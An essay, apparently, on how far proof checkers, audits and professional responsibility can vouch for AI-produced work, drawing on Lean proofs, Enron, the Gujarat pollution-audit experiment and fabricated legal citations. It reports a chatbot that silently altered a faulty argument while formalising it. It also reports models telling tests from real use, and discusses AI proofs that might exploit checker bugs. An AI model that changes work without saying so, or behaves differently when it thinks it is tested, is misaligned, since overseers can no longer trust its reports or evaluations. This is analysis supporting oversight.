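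On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, and that the three withdrawn papers had none.

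That is weaker evidence for Lean than it may seem. All three papers failed because of one mistake, and more than half of the 722 had no code. The better reason to expect fewer such errors in the checked papers is that a sign error normally makes a step invalid, and the kernel rejects invalid steps.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people rushed to run a checker on it. Mathematicians would once have waited for a few specialists to read a proof of this importance and vouch for it.

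### What a checker leaves to people

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions about a checked proof: whether it is valid, whether its formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, establishes only validity.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number that is 3 or more. The Xena Project's post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

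That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code had covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, a proof would have passed the kernel's check but established far less than its title suggested.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's release, although the company did not hide it. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) describes a worse case. The website, which invites people to point AI agents at open problems, had a headline count of 2,616 solutions by December, but reviewers had already classified many of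 its machine-checked submissions as answers to the wrong question.

A statement also depends on its definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and a Xena Project post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes sense if most mistakes would have made the theorem false, but the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

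Finally, a proof can rest on an assumption its author slipped in. Lean's manual describes a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader can spot any beyond the three standard ones. The Xena Project recommends checking the axioms, whether the code runs, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying these tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

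Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people would still need to read in an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, which contained ten results. The proofs took up 379 times as much space as the statements, so a reader could skip more than 99% of the code. But the statements used 218 definitions written specially for the release, and according to OpenAI's own records, AI agents did the review. Judging whether such definitions match the usual ones requires knowing both Lean and the specialist field, and few people know both.

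One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still in dispute four weeks later. A critic had objected that the groups in the proof failed a condition that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a problem that could not be settled by reading the statement, yet they also report that the formal statement includes the condition in its standard form. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups meet the condition, and the objection can be right only if the kernel is faulty. The kernel could not check whether the release's other definitions, such as that of a "group von Neumann algebra", are the ones Connes had in mind.

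Kallel and El Louadi argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that a machine could not also check whether a formal statement matches the informal question it is meant to capture. To compare the two, the machine would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to ask whether that version was faithful. They conclude that the process always ends in a human judgement. Their argument shows that it must end in a judgement rather than a proof, but not that a person must make that judgement. An AI system that had read the whole literature might judge this well. People would then rely on the system's track record, as they do with a human expert, and would lose the security of a proof.

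The code can also differ from the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

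Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. For instance, the written proof bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They argue that the Lean check does not cover the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong, and they accept that the theorem is correct. At the clinic, a correct dose might likewise come with an explanation that nobody has checked.

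### Whether a proof needs readers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on the idea of proving programs correct by machine. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read it, criticised it and used it. They thought a computer's verification of a program could never earn the same belief, because it is long and unreadable and nobody would scrutinise or use it in that way.

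In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew their argument, this time against OpenAI's October release. They call an unreadable machine proof an intellectual dead end that "fails to function as a proof at all". This is partly a dispute over the word "proof". The claim that matters for trust is that nobody can have good reason to believe a result that nobody has read, and recent work counts against it. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used AI to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Nobody will read all 180 million lines, but a programmer who understands the properties has better evidence that the libraries have them than ordinary testing could give.

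Some of DeMillo and Lipton's objections also misdescribe what a user has to trust. They count the reasoning of the AI model that produced the proof, but the kernel's check does not depend on that reasoning. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that the automated process is fragile. The three papers withdrawn on 7 October had no Lean code, so their failure is a reason to use a checker.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). That is true of most people, who will never run the check. But a sceptic with a big enough computer can repeat it, which they can't do with a professor's opinion. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines, the Xena Project's post describes running out of memory while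 trying to check it. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside reviewer who has to borrow the company's machine is less independent than one who can use a laptop.

Two of the 1979 paper's themes have lasted better. One is that people have to argue their way to the right definitions. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the formula, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula was about, and they could not have used a checker to make that choice.

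A proof is worth more once people understand it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a readable version of the proof the same day, tracing its main ideas to earlier work, and one of them later made the result more precise. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics is about understanding, and that its usefulness depends on understanding because people who lack it cannot work out what they need to ask. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's help but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

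The man with the irregular heartbeat may not care much about understanding, as long as the advice is right. Cohn's argument still affects him, because somebody has to decide what "right" means in his case, and he can't write that specification himself.

Readers are also becoming scarce relative to proofs. Suppose ten people in a field can judge whether a formal statement is faithful, and each spends ten hours a month doing so. If each statement takes 20 hours, they can judge five a month. Kallel and El Louadi put the computing cost of each August result below $2,000, so a company spending $100,000 a month could produce at least fifty results in that time. Kallel and El Louadi treat the supply of readers as fixed for the next few years. AI assistance might change that, and so would their recommendation to use standard definitions wherever they exist, if it became a habit.

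### Who checks the checker

The kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton support this point with a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns code people can read into instructions a machine can run, and Thompson described a rigged one. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds a password that always works. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the new version. The attacker can then delete every trace from the readable code, and an inspector who reads all of it will find nothing wrong.

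One reply, which David A. Wheeler set out in 2005, is to use a second compiler from an unrelated source. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's readable code with it, then compiles the same code again with the resulting program. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from that code. A trick can go undetected only if the second compiler contains it too.

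Lean's developers rely on the same idea, which they needed in 2026 when AI systems became very good at finding bugs in the kernel. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Lean accepted several invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independently written checker called nanoda also missed the errors. A second checker can't catch the first one's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

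de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the response. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. One, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. AI wrote it under Breitner's supervision. Because the compiler that built con-leche might still have a bug, Breitner also used AI to translate it into another programming language with its own compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to appear in both.

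None of this gives certainty. The proof about con-leche, for example, relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks where an AI system might try to cheat. Breitner calls that worry theoretical, having seen no AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass the strict check and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

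Even so, O'Neill's regress is much less of a problem here. People still have to trust a handful of short programs, but different people wrote them, and anyone can try to break them, as many do. Judging by the evidence from 2026, a mismatch between the formal statement and the advertised result is a much more common problem than a faulty kernel.

### Where specifications run out

Software can meet its specification without doing what the customer wanted. If a company asks for a program that sorts patients by age, but specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same patients as the input solves the problem, because everyone already agrees what sorting is.

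Much professional work lacks such agreement. British company law requires a company's accounts to give a "true and fair view". Directors must depart from a detailed accounting rule if, in special circumstances, following it would prevent such a view. Under the law, the rules are therefore an incomplete specification, and a program that checked every rule could pass accounts that mislead their readers.

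"Reasonable care" is even harder to specify in advance, because courts often decide what it required only after something has gone wrong. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned their crews about. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, so both boats would have passed a checklist based on normal practice. The court found the owners at fault anyway, holding that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

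A diagnosis looks easier to check, since a biopsy or the course of the illness may later show whether it was right, and testers can use such cases to measure how often an AI system is correct. But accuracy in a given case doesn't show how good the reasoning was, because a careful doctor can miss a rare disease and a careless one can guess correctly. Where no later finding settles the matter, testers usually grade the system against the opinion of other doctors, so it would lose marks for seeing something they had all missed. Doctors also rely on skill they can't fully put into words, which makes good work harder to specify.

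The clinic can still test that its system never recommends more than the maximum dose and always asks about previous bleeds, and it can compare the system's advice with that of several specialists. But it can't infer from a perfect score that the advice is good, because the score covers only the parts of good advice that somebody managed to write down.

Test results can also mislead if a system recognises that it is being tested, a weakness that proofs do not share. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading AI models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. If the clinic's system recognised all 600 checks as tests, a clean result would put a limit on its error rate only for cases it takes for tests. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines the work people will actually use,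 so a system cannot pass by performing well only on tests. The clinic can get part of this benefit by checking a random sample of real cases after the system has answered them.

### From fully to barely specifiable tasks

The table runs roughly from work that people can specify completely to work that they can hardly specify at all.

| Task | What people can specify in advance | What they still have to judge |
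|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem stated in standard definitions | Everything that makes the proof valid | Whether the theorem matters |
| Proving a theorem that needs thousands of lines of new definitions | Every step of the proof | Whether the definitions mean what mathematicians mean |
| Securing a software library | Particular properties, such as never reading memory it shouldn't | Whether an attacker could do harm without breaking them |
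| Calculating a dose of a blood thinner | Limits for age, weight, kidney function and other medicines | Whether the records are right and the patient is typical |
| Diagnosing an illness | The answers to past cases that later findings settled | How far to investigate, and what to make of conflicting signs |
| Preparing a company's accounts | Most of the accounting rules | Estimates of uncertain values, and when a rule would mislead |
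| Taking reasonable care | A few clear minimum standards | Which further precautions the situation calls for |

Most jobs combine tasks from several rows. When the clinic's system advises the man with the irregular heartbeat, a simple program can block any dose above the limit without relying on anyone's reputation. Whether he should take the drug at all depends partly on his own priorities. Kallel and El Louadi warn against reporting a mechanical pass as if it settled a question of meaning. They recommend making a named person responsible for reviewing the specification and giving that person time to do it, because this review is the step most likely to be skipped unnoticed.

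## Whether audits find what matters: accounting and certification

Nobody can fully specify what makes a set of accounts true and fair, and investors cannot check a company's accounts themselves. They still invest based on those accounts, partly because an independent auditor has signed them. People who call for audits of AI systems often have financial auditing in mind, and its long history gives some idea of where audits work and where they fail.

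### How a financial audit works

A company's managers write its accounts, and an auditor from an outside firm checks them against accounting standards, which cover matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. Separate auditing standards govern how much evidence the auditor must collect. The auditor looks only for errors above a threshold called materiality, the size at which a mistake could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so the threshold might be 1 million for a company that earns 20 million before tax.

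The auditor also doesn't read every document. Suppose the company paid 100,000 invoices. If she picks 59 at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the invoices contain errors. If 5% did, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

This is good evidence against widespread carelessness but poor evidence against theft. If an employee steals 3 million through one false invoice, the sample has a 0.06% chance of including it. Auditors therefore often give large invoices a better chance of selection. If that chance is proportional to an invoice's value, the probability of selecting the false one in 59 draws rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45%. The auditor must still recognise it as false, and a careful thief will have forged the paperwork.

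Some of the most important figures can't be confirmed from paperwork. If the company bought a chain of shops for 50 million, judging whether the chain is still worth that requires forecasts of future sales, and the managers who make the forecasts may earn bonuses on the reported profit. Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means the auditor should question what managers tell her and look for evidence against it.

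At the end of an audit, the auditor signs an opinion giving "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material error, whether from mistake or fraud. Independence rules forbid her to own shares in the client, and in many countries a public regulator inspects samples of auditors' work. An audit therefore combines written standards, the judgement of the auditor who signs, and institutions that can punish her, so its failures are evidence about all three.

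### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and it had built its reputation on standing up to clients. According to a story the firm often told, its founder had refused to approve a railway company's misleading accounts and lost the client. The firm had audited Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, since the 1980s.

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it claimed not to control. The accounting rules of the time allowed this if, among other conditions, an outside investor had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital. Because the threshold was precise, Enron knew exactly how little outside money it needed. In one partnership, Chewco, part of the outsider's 3% turned out to depend on cash from Enron's side, so the debts belonged in Enron's accounts. In November 2001 Enron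 corrected its accounts back to 1997, which removed nearly $600 million of profit, and within a month it was bankrupt.

On Klein and Leffler's account of reputation, Andersen had strong reason to refuse to sign. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep the client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, after Enron complained, the firm stopped Carl Bass, an Andersen expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from advising on the audit. Bass had used his professional judgement to identify part of the problem, but the firm was not willing to lose a client over it.

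Andersen did eventually lose business because of its damaged reputation. In January 2002 the firm admitted that staff had destroyed Enron documents. Large clients such as Merck and Delta Air Lines left before a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then almost nothing remained of a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. The threat of ruin had not protected Enron's investors. A large penalty deters cheating only if discovery is reasonably likely and the people making the decision expect to bear the loss.

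Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of the audit now has to change every five years, and chief executives have to certify the accounts personally. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The company being audited still pays for the audit.

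### What inspectors find

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) grades each audit it inspects by how much improvement the audit needs. Because the two measures differ, readers can compare each country's figures with those of the year before, but not with the other country's.

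| Audits inspected | What counts as a failure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, the "Big Four" firms | Too little evidence for the opinion | 20% | 8% |
| US, auditors of brokerage firms | Any fault under US standards | More than 75% | 66% |
| UK, six largest firms | More than limited improvements needed | 14% | 17% |
| UK, other firms that audit listed companies, banks or insurers | More than limited improvements needed | 62% | 54% |

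The figures for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026), and those for brokerage firms from Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The British figures come from the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), which covers 116 audits. Three of those needed significant improvements, down from ten a year earlier. The last row of the table covers only thirteen audits in the latest year, so its trend means little.

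The improvement at the American Big Four is startling. At EY, inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and in three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but either the audits or the inspections could have changed. The published rate is

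published rate = true rate × share of deficiencies that inspectors find and publish

If 20% of audits were deficient in both years, but inspectors published all the deficient ones in the first year and only 40% of them in the second, the published deficiency rate would fall from 20% to 8% even though audits had not improved.

Kramer suspects that something like this happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but nothing similar this time. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Firms can also contest draft findings in private, and the four reports' dates were spread over nine weeks, which might reflect successful challenges.

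Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY credits its own efforts, and one of its executives told CFO Dive that the firm had been "very focused on improvements". The same inspectors found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped finding fault in general. But Kramer suspects that the regulator favoured the largest firms. Because the law keeps the process confidential, investors cannot tell whether to trust the regulator, the last checker in the chain. Kramer points out that clients' audit committees can ask their auditor for the draft findings, which the firm is free to share.

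The British reports are more informative about what auditors get wrong. The most common problem was in auditing impairment, that is, whether an asset such as the chain of shops has lost value. FRC inspectors found fault with this work in 49% of the audits where they examined it, usually because the auditor had not properly tested managers' assumptions. When firms investigated such failures, they found that auditors had relied too much on the previous year's work and tended to favour evidence for what they already believed. This supports the argument that audits are weakest where good work depends on judgement. It also suggests that auditors may not exercise professional judgement even when an audit calls for it.

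### Who finds frauds

An auditor can follow every standard and still miss what matters to the people relying on her. Fraud cases offer a partial test of this. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15% and managers' reviews found 13%. External auditors found only about 2%, although 83% of the victim organisations had their accounts externally audited.

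Much of this follows from materiality. Nine in ten cases involved stealing or misusing the organisation's assets. The median loss in those cases was $100,000, far too small for an auditor of a large company to look for. Only 6% of cases involved false accounts, where the median loss was $1 million. The frauds that external auditors found were typically larger than those exposed by tips. Many fraudsters also prepared for checks, and 39% created false paper documents.

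Counting detected frauds leaves out deterrence, another benefit of audit. If a clerk decides not to steal because the auditors are coming, there is no fraud for a survey to count. Among the victims in the ACFE report, those with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and found the fraud after 12 months instead of 15. This is weak evidence that audit limits fraud, because organisations that pay for audits probably take other precautions too. Victims that used surprise audits had half the median loss of those that didn't, and found the fraud in half the time. A thief can't prepare for an unannounced audit, just as an AI system can't behave differently for a test it doesn't recognise.

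Many frauds come to light through tips from colleagues who notice something odd. If a company replaces those colleagues with AI agents, it will lose some of its best fraud detection unless the agents report what they see. External auditors have not been finding enough fraud to make up for that loss.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect an audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors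 evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and it had to accept that auditor.
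- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories still audited under the old rules, to measure how honest those audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories just under the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, while the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings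 as legal.

Under the new rules, the share of false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some firms worked under both systems at once, which helps rule out the possibility that better auditors were simply keener to join the new scheme. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so they evidently knew how to audit honestly and did so when it paid.

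About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of the effect is uncertain, since it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator acted on them. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for small violations, but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

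Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. Some evidence suggests that other parts mattered too. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at factories under the old rules. But the researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite the checks, and without checks an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

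Reputation rewards sellers for pleasing whoever chooses them. In the old market, factory managers chose the auditors and wanted lenient reports, so reputation worked against honesty. The regulator and the people living near the factories needed accurate reports but had no say in the choice. Andersen had a similar problem, since investors relied on its opinion but Enron could replace it.

The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to company accounts, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again, while a second auditor's different valuation of a chain of shops is only another opinion. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time. Even a milder proposal, to make companies change audit firms regularly, failed in Congress in 2002, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange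 Commission supported it. Audits of AI systems could adopt more of the Gujarat reforms where a second auditor can rerun the first one's tests on the same version of the system.

### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Technology companies also choose and pay the auditors who certify them. An American company that wants to sell software to large businesses usually needs a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. Start-ups such as Delve, founded in 2023, sell software that prepares companies for the audit. The auditor is supposed to design its own tests and reach its own conclusions.

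*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a post by an anonymous client of the company Delve, alleges that this separation had broken down. According to the post, leaked Delve files included practically identical security reports for hundreds of clients. It accuses Delve of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and the audit firms of simply signing. Clients could allegedly adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. When clients asked about the leak, Delve denied everything and, by deepdelver's account, blamed jealous competitors. The allegations are one-sided and come from a dissatisfied customer, but the post links to the leaked reports, so readers can compare them.

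By the author's account, Delve first asked for $15,000, then accepted $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that price it added a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. The whole fee, spent on testing alone, would have paid only $30 an hour. Even if the worst allegations are false, the price was below the plausible cost of the work. As in Gujarat, outsiders could have recognised that warning without technical knowledge.

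The client had doubts but was reassured by the well-known companies on Delve's customer list. It adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It wanted the certificate to win customers, and those customers were the ones who needed a real examination. Better record-keeping would not have helped them, since a hash chain only protects records from later alteration, even if the records are invented meeting minutes.

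### New York's audit of hiring algorithms

A government can require audits, as New York City did for AI used in hiring. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool.

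The main calculation is an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The law also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a program that selected applicants at random could get an excellent score.

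Few employers have published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may use no such tools. Each employer also decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to count, so one with an embarrassing result can conclude that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

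In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising when applicants may never learn that a program rejected them. Under the new rules in Gujarat, engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, so the checks did not depend on complaints.

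### Auditors who use AI

Auditors are beginning to rely on AI. A program can read all 100,000 invoices instead of 59, which removes sampling uncertainty. It cannot solve the problem of forged paperwork as easily, and it does not settle what the chain of shops is worth. The FRC says some firms have moved beyond minor tasks and now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation. The FRC expects agents that coordinate several tasks to follow soon.

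Inspectors judge an audit largely by its file, so an AI tool that writes a full and well-organised account of how the auditor challenged management could improve a firm's inspection results even if nobody challenged management any harder. Inspectors could guard against this by questioning the people who did the work or by repeating some of it themselves, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The firms had procedures for testing a tool before release, and some tracked how many staff used it, but they did not formally measure its effect on audit quality. Without that measurement, a firm cannot tell how much human checking its tools still need.

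## Whether responsibility and reputation keep professionals careful: law

If having to answer for their work makes professionals careful, it should make lawyers careful with court papers. Lawyers sign these papers personally, and the papers go straight to an opponent who has every reason to look for faults, whereas an auditor's mistakes can stay hidden in a confidential file for years.

### How lawyers earn trust

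Few clients can judge legal advice, because the result of a case doesn't reliably show how well it was argued. They have other reasons to trust a lawyer. She must usually pass examinations and a character check before a court or regulator admits her to practice. She then owes her client competence and confidentiality, so he can tell her damaging facts without fearing that she will pass them on. She also owes the court a duty of candour, which forbids her to knowingly mislead a judge and, in the United States, even requires her to disclose a binding decision that hurts her own side if her opponent has missed it.

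A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, her signature certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and that her legal arguments have a proper basis. If they don't, the judge can fine her or make her pay the other side's costs, and a disciplinary body can suspend or disbar her. Her client can also sue for malpractice, but he normally has to prove that a careful lawyer would have got him a better result.

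Using AI does not reduce any of these duties. The law firm CMS, discussing the recent English judgment in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, warns that a solicitor who lets false citations reach the court bears the professional risk even if somebody else's AI system produced them.

Invented citations are a good test of whether lawyers check what AI gives them. A citation includes the case's name, volume and page, so anyone with a good legal database can quickly find out whether the case exists. Checking takes diligence but hardly any judgement. A lawyer who cites an invented case is also likely to be caught, and the penalty can be severe, so this is where concern for reputation should be most effective at keeping lawyers careful.

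### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their firm had only a limited database subscription. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for "doubling down" instead of admitting the mistake. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

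Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in 2025. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. The total was 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

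The total can only grow, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

But Charlotin often finds cases late. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, his total includes 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than he had found by late December. If he finds as many late cases this time, they could easily erase the fall between the first quarter and the third.

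Even an accurate count would not measure how careful lawyers are. Let a be the number of filings that people draft with AI, m the share of those drafts that contain an invented citation, u the share of these that the filer submits without removing it, and q the share of those that a court notices. Then

cases = a × m × u × q

Responsibility is supposed to lower u. Suppose a is 100,000, m is 10%, u is 20% and q is 50%, which gives 1,000 cases. If three times as many people use AI and greater care halves u to 10%, the number of cases rises to 1,500. If better tools then cut m to 4% but people return to their old habits and u goes back to 20%, the number falls to 1,200. A change in the number of cases therefore doesn't show by itself whether people have become more careful.

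Nobody knows a or q. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates a tiny error rate by dividing the known cases by a total based on roughly 200 million filings. It acknowledges that courts miss some invented citations and that many of those filings involved no AI.

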